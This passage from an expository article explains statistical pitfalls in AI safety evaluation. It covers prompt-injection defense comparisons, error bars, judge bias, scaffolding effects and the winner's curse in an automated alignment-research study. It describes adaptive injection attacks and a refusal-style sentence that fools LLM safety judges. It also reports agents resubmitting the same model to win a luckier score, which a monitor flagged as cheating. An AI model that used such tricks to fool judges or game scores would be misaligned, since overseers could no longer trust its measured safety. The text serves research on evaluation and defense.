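|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard and DataFilter try to recognize and remove planted instructions. The other four restrict what the agent may do. Under the fixed attack, PIGuard tied with CaMeL for first place, and ROPE looked worse than both. Under AutoDojo's attacks, PIGuard did far worse than ROPE, while CaMeL stayed at zero. The fixed test missed a large difference between PIGuard and CaMeL and ranked PIGuard and ROPE in the wrong order.

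These results partly justify CaMeL's complexity, although CaMeL again greatly reduced usefulness. Ma and colleagues did not test the Sanitizer. The most similar defense they tested is DataFilter, which also uses a language model to return a cleaned version of a tool's output. But DataFilter's model is specially trained, so its 33.4% is only a rough indication of how the Sanitizer would do.

A lower score under AutoDojo than under the fixed attack doesn't mean a defense is stronger against adaptive attackers. Ma and colleagues required every AutoDojo attack to be newly written, whereas a real attacker could also reuse an old one. The higher of the two scores is therefore the better estimate of the risk. They ran each test once and say they don't treat small differences as findings.

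Newer models again leave little room for a defense to show a gain. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense in 0.3% of cases (about one in 389), and AutoDojo raised the rate only to 1.8%. Almost any defense would look excellent on that model, and neither test could show whether the defense had contributed anything.

Success rate under AgentDojo's standard attack remains a popular measure. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) prominently reports a rate of zero. One part of the defense removes suspicious text using fixed rules, one of which matches the format of that attack. Another part checks whether the recipient of a message or payment came from the user or from a trusted data field, which doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. This second part is a better reason than the zero result to expect protection against new attacks. Lim and colleagues also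 used attacks from AutoDojo, but they replayed a released set that Ma and colleagues had optimized against Progent, so this was a fixed test of SPILLWAY rather than an adaptive one.

### Options for a saturated test

The simplest option is to retire the benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance what would trigger retirement or revision, and Anthropic has used a similar rule in its automated research, admitting only benchmarks on which scores could still improve. Retirement stops papers from reporting empty gains, but once everyone moves to a new test, nobody can tell whether this year's method beats one from two years ago unless someone reruns the older method. Running a few well-known methods on both tests during the changeover would help relate the old results to the new ones.

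Hardening the benchmark restores headroom, and the mildest way to do it is to add more questions of the same kind. At a failure rate of 2%, 200 prompts produce about 4 failures and 2,000 produce about 40. A fall from 40 to 10 is far too large to attribute to chance. Old and new scores remain comparable if the added questions are as difficult as the originals. The larger benchmark costs more to run, and it can't reveal kinds of failure that the original questions never tested.

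Adaptive attacks can reveal differences between defenses that an easy benchmark misses, but they make scores harder to compare. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's overall attack success rate was 26.0% after two rounds of optimization and 30.8% after twelve. With the standard six rounds, it ranged from 24.9% to 28.0% depending on which language model wrote the attacks. Results from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same attacking model and the same number of rounds. Attack success rates will also rise as attacking models improve, so researchers need to rerun old defenses alongside new ones. For security, adaptive attacks are still worth using, because a score against outdated attacks is little evidence of present risk, even if it is easier to compare.

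A saturated benchmark can also serve as a regression check, a routine test that a new version hasn't lost an ability the old one had. This keeps scores comparable over time and takes little effort. A model that suddenly fails 30 of 200 simple requests has an obvious problem. But the check is insensitive to small changes, for the same reason the benchmark can't show small gains. A rise from 1 failure to 4 is as easy to explain by chance as a fall from 4 to 1. Papers should report the results of a regression check as evidence that nothing broke, not as evidence that a method improved safety.

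Another option is to give more weight to difficult questions. Item response theory, which comes from the design of school and university exams, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. Spagliardi and colleagues applied it to six safety benchmarks with the formula

P(safe answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability to answer safely, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates safer from less safe models. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Take two models with abilities of 1 and 2. On an easy question with a = 1 and b = −3, they answer safely 98% and 99% of the time, so the question hardly distinguishes them. On a harder and sharper question with a = 2 and b = 1.5, they answer safely 27% and 73% of the time.

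On a set of 1,000 adversarial conversations from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. The ability estimates for those 67 models still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present these estimates as a way to distinguish models that look equally safe, with scores such as 0.957 and 0.999. But those scores mean 43 failures and 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, so a simple count already distinguishes the models. Across the six benchmarks, the ability estimates ranked models almost exactly as the ordinary scores did (correlations of 0.97 or higher).

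The method can't add information that the answers don't contain. A question adds a²P(1 − P) to the precision of an ability estimate, where P is the model's chance of answering safely. With a = 1, this is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.0099 when P is 99%, about 25 times less. If a model finds nearly every question easy, its estimated ability depends on the few questions it failed.

Item response theory is more useful for making tests shorter. On AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 items, choosing each question based on the model's previous answers produced a ranking after six questions that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. But models then answer different questions, so their scores can be compared only through the fitted formula. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend giving every model the same subset of questions when comparability matters most. Difficulty estimates also depend on which models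 supplied the data, so adding a new generation of models and refitting the formula can change every model's score. If researchers publish the result for every question, others can at least rescore old models on the new scale.

A single ability score also assumes that the benchmark measures a single trait. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench with 81 models. They fitted several versions of the formula to part of the data and measured each version's prediction error on the rest. The error was 0.470 for the standard version with one ability and 0.322 for a more flexible version with one ability. It fell to 0.258 for a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and copyright requests. Weighting HarmBench's questions by difficulty would therefore produce a more complicated average of several traits. Separate scores for the three kinds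 of request would be easier to interpret.

Another option is to examine how models solve the questions they get right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions from different models, then used the comparisons to predict how those models would do on harder questions. The predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores, but that baseline was very weak because it assumed that every new model was exactly as capable as the average model of the previous half-year. A forecast that allowed for the usual rate of progress would have been a fairer comparison. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. The study covered skills in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and nobody has yet shown that a model's correct refusals can predict in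 the same way how it will respond to a harder attack.

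## How large must a difference be to count as more than noise?

If researchers repeated a safety test with other prompts, a retrained copy of the model or a different judge, the score would change somewhat. A gain is evidence for a method only if it is larger than the differences such changes produce by themselves. Error bars in papers usually show the standard error across prompts, which covers variation from the choice of prompts but not from retraining the model or changing the judge.

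| Source of variation | Does the usual error bar cover it? |
|---|---|
| Which prompts the benchmark contains | Yes |
| Chance in the model's answers | Yes |
| Chance in training (the random seed) | No |
| The LLM judge | Its random slips, but not its consistent biases |
| The prompt format and the software around the model | No |

### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of similar prompts. If a model carries out a share p of n harmful requests, the standard error of that share is

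SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

It estimates how much the share would typically vary from one sample of prompts to the next. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured share is a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true rate for about 95% of samples. When two models answer separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

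Suppose the worked example had used 200 harmful requests instead of 400 and produced the same rates. The standard error would be 2.8 points for the untreated model's 20% and 1.9 points for the new loss function's 8%, so the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points. The fall of 12 points would be about 3.5 standard errors. A method that did nothing would produce a gap that large roughly once in 2,000 tests.

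The new loss function's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning (8% against 9%), by contrast, could be noise. Its standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −4.5 to +6.5 points, and the new loss could be considerably better or worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Even with all 400 requests, the interval runs from −2.9 to +4.9.

The number of prompts needed to detect a true difference δ is

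n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a difference between 8% and 9% would require testing each method on about 12,200 prompts, but HarmBench has only 510. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many prompts, because δ is squared.

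### Scoring both methods on the same prompts

These formulas waste information if both models answered the same prompts. Some requests are hard for almost any model to refuse, and this shared difficulty cancels out when researchers compare the models prompt by prompt. Only the prompts on which the models disagree then matter. If model A alone fails on b prompts and model B alone fails on c, then

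difference = (b − c)/n

SE of difference = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n)

Suppose that in the 200-request test, only the model with ordinary fine-tuning fails on four requests, and only the model trained with the new loss fails on two others. The models then disagree on 3% of the requests. The difference is still 1 point, but comparing the models request by request cuts its standard error from 2.8 to about 1.2 points. The 95% interval shrinks to between −1.4 and +3.4 points, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 2,300 requests instead of 12,200. Miller calls this reduction in error "free" because it needs no further testing, but it does require each model's result on every request, which readers can't recover from two percentages.

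Two models trained from the same start on the same data could realistically disagree on only 3% of prompts, but unrelated models are likely to disagree more often. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance for a single model with failure rate p. At a failure rate of 8%, the two models would disagree on about 7% of prompts, and the standard error would be 1.9 points. The rule comes mainly from tests of coding, mathematics and similar skills, so it is only a rough guide for safety benchmarks.

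Even a paired comparison doesn't distinguish the 1-point advantage from noise. With six disagreements, chance alone would produce a four-to-two split or a more uneven one 69% of the time.

### Several versions of one prompt

The usual formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Safety benchmarks often break this assumption by including several wordings, translations or disguises of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so researchers learn less from five versions of one request than from five separate requests.

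Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for how closely results within a group agree. If every group has m prompts and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the correction is approximately

clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 200 prompts were 40 requests in five wordings each, and ρ were 0.5, the standard error of the 8% rate would rise from 1.9 to 3.3 points. If all five wordings of a request always gave the same result, the standard error would be 4.3 points, the same as for a test with 40 prompts.

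The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. AgentDojo's test cases need the same correction because they combine the same user tasks and attacker goals in different ways.

### When the test is small

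With few prompts, the usual formula can give absurd results. A model that fails on one of 20 prompts has a failure rate of 5% and a 95% interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. If it fails on none, the standard error is zero, as though the test had proved that the model never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples.) They simulated tests of models whose true scores they knew and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly resamples the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

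For a single score, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For one failure in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. The Bayesian version starts by treating every true failure rate as equally likely, then updates on the results, and gives 1.2% to 23.8%. At 16 failures in 200, the choice matters much less, with 4.2–11.8% from the usual formula and 5.0–12.6% from Wilson's.

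Bayesian methods can also compare two models and give the probability that one is better. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, 16 failures in 200 against 18 in 200 gives a probability of about 64% that the new loss has the lower failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues also provide versions for paired and clustered results. In their simulations of small clustered tests, Miller's correction still gave intervals that were too narrow, and only the Bayesian method that modelled the clusters was reliable.

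Miller agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about large benchmarks, where all these methods give nearly the same answer. But small samples are common in safety research, partly because papers divide a benchmark into categories and report each separately. F1, the main score on R-Judge, requires other methods at any sample size because it isn't a simple average of results for individual prompts.

### Repeated answers and repeated training

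A model can refuse a request in one conversation and carry it out in the next. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites an experiment in which random sampling changed the model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging several answers to each prompt. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions of widely varying difficulty, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further answers help less and less, because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, ten answers to each of 200 prompts give a less precise result than one answer to each of 2,000 prompts.

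Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most likely next word, also removes most of this noise. But Miller advises against it because it changes what the test measures. A model that would otherwise comply with a request in 30% of conversations might refuse every time at temperature zero and seem perfectly safe.

Some papers report the spread of scores over several runs of the whole benchmark. This spread measures only the noise in the models' answers. Wang gives the example of two models that each give the same answers on every run, one scoring 50 out of 100 and the other 52. The spread is zero for both, yet a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

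Sampling repeated answers from one trained model can't show how much results vary between training runs either. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts from a fixed model and acknowledges that this doesn't replace retraining with several seeds. The choice of seed can change safety scores a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, though chance in the answers contributed to that range. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes and found differences of up to 2.3 points in harmful responses and 8.0 points in over-refusal on XSTest.

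If scores have a standard deviation of s across seeds, and the two methods use m_A and m_B seeds, the standard error becomes approximately

√(SE² + s²/m_A + s²/m_B)

In *AUDITPLAN*'s tests, s was 1.6 points. With one training run per method, that would raise the paired standard error in the worked example from 1.2 to 2.6 points. Five runs of each method would lower it to 1.6, whereas adding prompts without adding runs would never lower it below 2.3. Both methods need repeated runs. *HARC* (2026) trained its own method with three seeds and each competitor with one, so an unlucky run could have made a competitor look worse than it is.

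Variation between training seeds matters when a paper recommends a training method, because readers will train their own models, but it doesn't matter to a company choosing between two finished models, because the company will deploy one of those exact models.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

Let s be the share of harmful answers that a judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

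measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If the judge's true positive rate s and false positive rate f are the same for both models, the measured gap is (s − f) times the true one. The judge understates the difference but keeps the models in the right order. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's, the order can reverse, and a larger benchmark will make the wrong result look more certain.

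A safety method can cause such a mismatch by changing the style of a model's answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 600 existing replies without otherwise changing them. When they put a refusal sentence in front of harmful replies, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Taking the majority of three verdicts only lowered this to 18.2%. In the 200-request example, a method that only taught the untreated model to open its 40 harmful answers this way would appear to cut harmful compliance from 20% to 16%.

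The size of this weakness depends heavily on the judge. The same sentence changed 0.4% of verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, and 1.7% of those by GPT-4o-mini when it was instructed to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different answer style could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers a judge missed.

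Changing judges can also change which model looks safest. Zhou and colleagues had eight judges score the original replies from four models, and each model ranked safest under at least one judge. All eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the replies, although one judge was a crude keyword search. But the language-model judges rated 93% to 100% of each model's replies unsafe, and resampling the replies often changed which model ranked safest, even with the same judge. The conflicting rankings could therefore be mostly sampling noise.

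*A Coin Flip for Safety* found a clearer reversal in a ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, which can try thousands of variations of a request until the judge flags an answer, seemed the most successful. But it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that humans confirmed as harmful. So many attempts give the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. The correction is incomplete because people labelled only answers that an initial judge had flagged, so they couldn't find harmful answers it had missed. Using several judges didn't reliably solve the problem, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

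Rescoring the same answers with a second judge is still a useful check. *Membrane* (2026), a defense for AI agents, repeated all 14,584 of its stored judgments using a judge model from another family. The undefended model's attack success rate rose by 10.4 points, which would make the defense look better. To find out which judge is right, people need to label a random sample of answers from both the defended and undefended models, including answers that were judged safe.

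### When only the software around the model changes

In late 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same math test on the same model and got different scores. They traced the difference to how their software extracted answers and how long it allowed answers to be. David Gringras, who describes the episode in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, then ran a large experiment on how such choices affect safety scores.

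*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected 62,808 observations from six models on four benchmarks and analyzed the 60,112 that remained after exclusions. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds (software that calls a model several times to complete one task). ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the results.

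Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points (95% interval: 6.4 to 8.1). Much of this drop seems to come from the question format. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Restoring the options on 200 questions recovered 40–91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but Gringras had decided in advance that differences within 2 points in either direction were too small to matter. A claim that a simple baseline "matches" a new method also needs to be tested against a margin set in advance, because the lack of a significant difference may only mean that the benchmark was too small to detect one. In the 200-request example, even the paired comparison is too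 imprecise to show that the two methods are within 2 points of each other.

Individual models changed much more than the averages did. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38.0 points when the models answered directly to 2.4 points under map-reduce.

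Gringras also gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in one format and Opus in the other. An LLM judge graded the open-ended answers, while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

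Errors in test software can produce gaps just as large. Gringras read the raw answers from one test and found that a bug in the code that extracted answers had produced a false gap of 48 points. His early summary of the study put the format gap on BBQ at 16.2 points, more than three times the figure in the revised paper.

A shift that affects both models equally cancels out when researchers compare a treated model with an untreated one. But Opus and Llama 4 changed in opposite directions, so shifts aren't always equal. Those models come from different companies, though, and two versions of one model may respond more alike, so the study can't show how often a safety method's gain disappears inside a scaffold. Developers who plan to use a method in an agent can check whether the gain remains by running the treated and untreated versions in that agent's software.

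## What happens to a gain when many variants are tried?

A standard error estimates how much a single score could vary by chance. But researchers developing a safety method usually score many versions of it, with different data, settings or random seeds, and publish the best one. Chance probably raised the best score, so that score tends to overstate how good the version is. This is selection bias, also known as the winner's curse.

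### The best of 150 equal variants

Suppose a group trains 150 variants of a method and scores each on its own sample of 200 harmful requests. Every variant has the same true harmful compliance rate, 8%, and each score has a standard error of 1.9 points. Many variants will score between 6% and 10%, but the best will score about 3%, which looks like a 5-point improvement over the typical variant.

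If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected exaggeration is the standard error times a factor that depends only on the number of variants.

| Variants tried | Factor | Exaggeration with a standard error of 1.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.3 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.2 points |

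Ten variants already produce more than half the exaggeration of 150, so the problem isn't limited to very large searches.

In practice, all the variants would probably answer the same 200 requests. An unusually easy set would raise all their scores, and only luck that differs between variants would affect which one wins. If any two variants disagree on 3% of the requests, as in the earlier paired comparison, the winner's false lead shrinks to about 2.3 points. Adding variation between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across seeds as in *AUDITPLAN*, raises it to about 4.8 points.

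If some variants really are better, part of the winner's lead over the average variant is real:

real share of the lead = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance from luck)

When the two variances are equal, about half of the lead is real. A search can therefore find a better method and still exaggerate its advantage. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that researchers define the winner's curse in several ways. For a safety claim, the most useful definition is the gap between the chosen method's score and its true performance.

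### Leaderboards and automated searches

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this exaggeration for the top entries on 14 language-model benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* and found that it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 software engineering tasks, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, which they estimated was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

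The researchers made these estimates by repeatedly drawing a random sample of a benchmark's tasks and ranking all the entries on it. They recorded how far the sample's winner scored above its result on the full benchmark, then scaled the average down because small samples are noisier than the full benchmark. As a check, they ranked the entries on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

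Xu and colleagues point out that private benchmarks have the same problem, because the bias comes from luck rather than leaked answers. Their correction covers only the entries on the leaderboard, so it can't account for versions that developers tried but never submitted.

A search can also adapt to a test when each new variant builds on the scores of earlier ones. In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six AI models to develop 34 methods of estimating a model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. The estimation error for those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error for a seventh model, which the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00. This evidence is limited because only one model was held out.

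*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents entered machine learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 points. That figure overstates the gain possible from selection without test scores, because choosing by test score also favors entries that scored well by chance.

Some machine learning benchmarks have stayed informative through years of reuse. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest this is because successful methods are usually short combinations of familiar choices, which leaves little room to exploit the quirks of one test set. They had an AI agent search for good models using feedback from a validation set, then compressed its strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens. Across eight datasets, fresh agents given only such a prompt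 and the training data largely matched the original results.

The check also detected overfitting when the researchers provoked it by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. This gap disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt.

These findings are less reassuring for safety benchmarks, because Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, while many safety benchmarks have a few hundred. At the same failure rate, the standard error with 200 prompts is five times as large as with 5,000, so luck has far more influence on which variant scores highest.

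### Testing the winner again

The most direct remedy is to retrain the winning variant with new seeds and score it on new prompts. In the example with 150 equal variants, the second score would average 8%, and the apparent improvement would disappear. The second score has to be used alone, since averaging the two would bring back half of the bias.

A held-out benchmark offers another check, but it stops being held out once researchers use it to choose among variants. If a group tries five equally good finalists on it and reports the best result, that score will be too good by about 1.2 standard errors on average.

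Preregistration means writing down the method, benchmark, scoring rule and comparison before seeing the results. It stops researchers from switching afterwards to whichever judge or group of prompts favors their method. It can't undo the bias from a search that has already happened, so it is most useful for the final test of the winning variant.

If a group reports how many variants it tried, readers can estimate how much the gain is likely to be exaggerated. The count should include discarded seeds, settings and stopping points, because each was another chance of a lucky result. The count also changes what a significant result means. If researchers compare 150 useless variants with the untreated model at the usual 5% level, about four will seem significantly better by chance. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.0003.

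### Automated research on ten alignment failures

In a study that first appeared in August 2026, Chen and colleagues used several of these remedies in a large search, in which AI agents developed training methods for ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model and shared the result with all five agents.

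The agents never saw the test questions and could not train on answers from a stronger model. They also had to describe each method before training, and the system froze the description so nobody could change it to fit the result. This is a limited form of preregistration, because the researchers could still pick the best of many scores.

The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for each failure. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of headroom closed on the k benchmarks:

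overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

A method that closes 90% of the headroom on one benchmark and 10% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%. A method that makes no gain on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% on one benchmark and 33.3% on another but scored only 26% overall, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third.

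The researchers used a benchmark only if the untreated model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. A lower score might mean that the model lacked a necessary ability, and a higher one would leave little room to improve. The upper limit also keeps noise small relative to the largest possible gain. With 200 questions, about the average in this study, the standard error at a starting score of 0.9 is 2.1 percentage points, or 21% of the largest possible gain. At a starting score of 0.5, it is 3.5 points but only 7% of the largest possible gain.

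| Failure | What the model does | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
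| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of 44 to 221 attempts on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing.

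### Results on tests the agents had not optimized

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untreated model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Since nobody had used the held-out scores to pick that method, this is good evidence that the improvements were not just luck.

The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation. A judge scores the worst behavior from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues correctly describe the held-out benchmark as a validation set and Petri as the test. Models treated with the chosen methods did better than the untreated model on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also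 worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard did not always produce safer models. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
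| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieved nearly all of the benefit. Luck near the top could explain this, but so could a limit on how safe such small models can become with 30 minutes of training. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Optimizing a single benchmark worked much less well. The method agents developed on one prompt-injection benchmark failed on two others, yet it closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection. If the researchers had checked only InjecAgent, they would have concluded that the method generalized. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had separately advised against relying on InjecAgent scores.

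In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents competed, with each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The median agent on each team found a method that closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On three benchmarks that a team had not optimized for, the average change from its winner was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

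### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures that these ideas addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison favors the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The humans submitted a written proposal and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. On deception, Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom on average over several runs, against 20% for the average human idea. But that average uses the best method from each run, so it still has selection bias. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents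 can try many ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas.

### What the checks let through

A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one cheating attempt, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. Removing such cases doesn't remove the winner's curse, because each of 150 honest attempts is also a chance to get a lucky score.

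Choosing the best of many variants can favor hidden errors as well as lucky scores. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues reply that their tasks have objective benchmarks, so success doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment. Objective benchmarks reduce the risk, but a search can still exploit a flawed benchmark or a weak check.

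The check for lost abilities was weak. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the new model's score lay entirely below the untreated model's interval. On the 200-prompt instruction-following test, a score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. The reported methods lowered this score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all of them passed the check.

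Requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference between the scores, because the gap must be √2 times as large when the scores are equally precise. Testing the difference would have flagged drops of about 8 or 9 points, so it would probably have flagged those five cases. The researchers say their check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

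Selection also favours methods close to the limit of what a check allows. In another experiment, agents worked on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The best method that passed every check closed 21.6% of the headroom, and its over-refusal result was exactly at the limit. A method that closed 48.0% failed because it refused too much. With 340 submissions, some may have passed the over-refusal check by luck, so the winner's side effects need a fresh test as much as its safety score does.

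The methods also became more complex and scored higher as the searches went on. But among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score was weaker or reversed, so the extra parts may have done nothing. Only ablations of the winning methods could show which parts mattered.

The researchers also ablated the search system, using sycophancy as the test case. The full system closed 23.3% of the headroom. Without the forum where agents shared results, it closed 17.1%. Without internet access but with a stored literature review, it closed 29.4%, and without either it closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same system differed by more than these gaps. The results therefore don't establish that the forum helps or that internet access hurts.

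### From a benchmark to a production model

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, acted as the agent and tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent was optimizing the Petri score in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 results, measured on ten chosen failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace Anthropic's full training.

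An earlier study produced an even more impressive benchmark score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents work on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score resembles headroom closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

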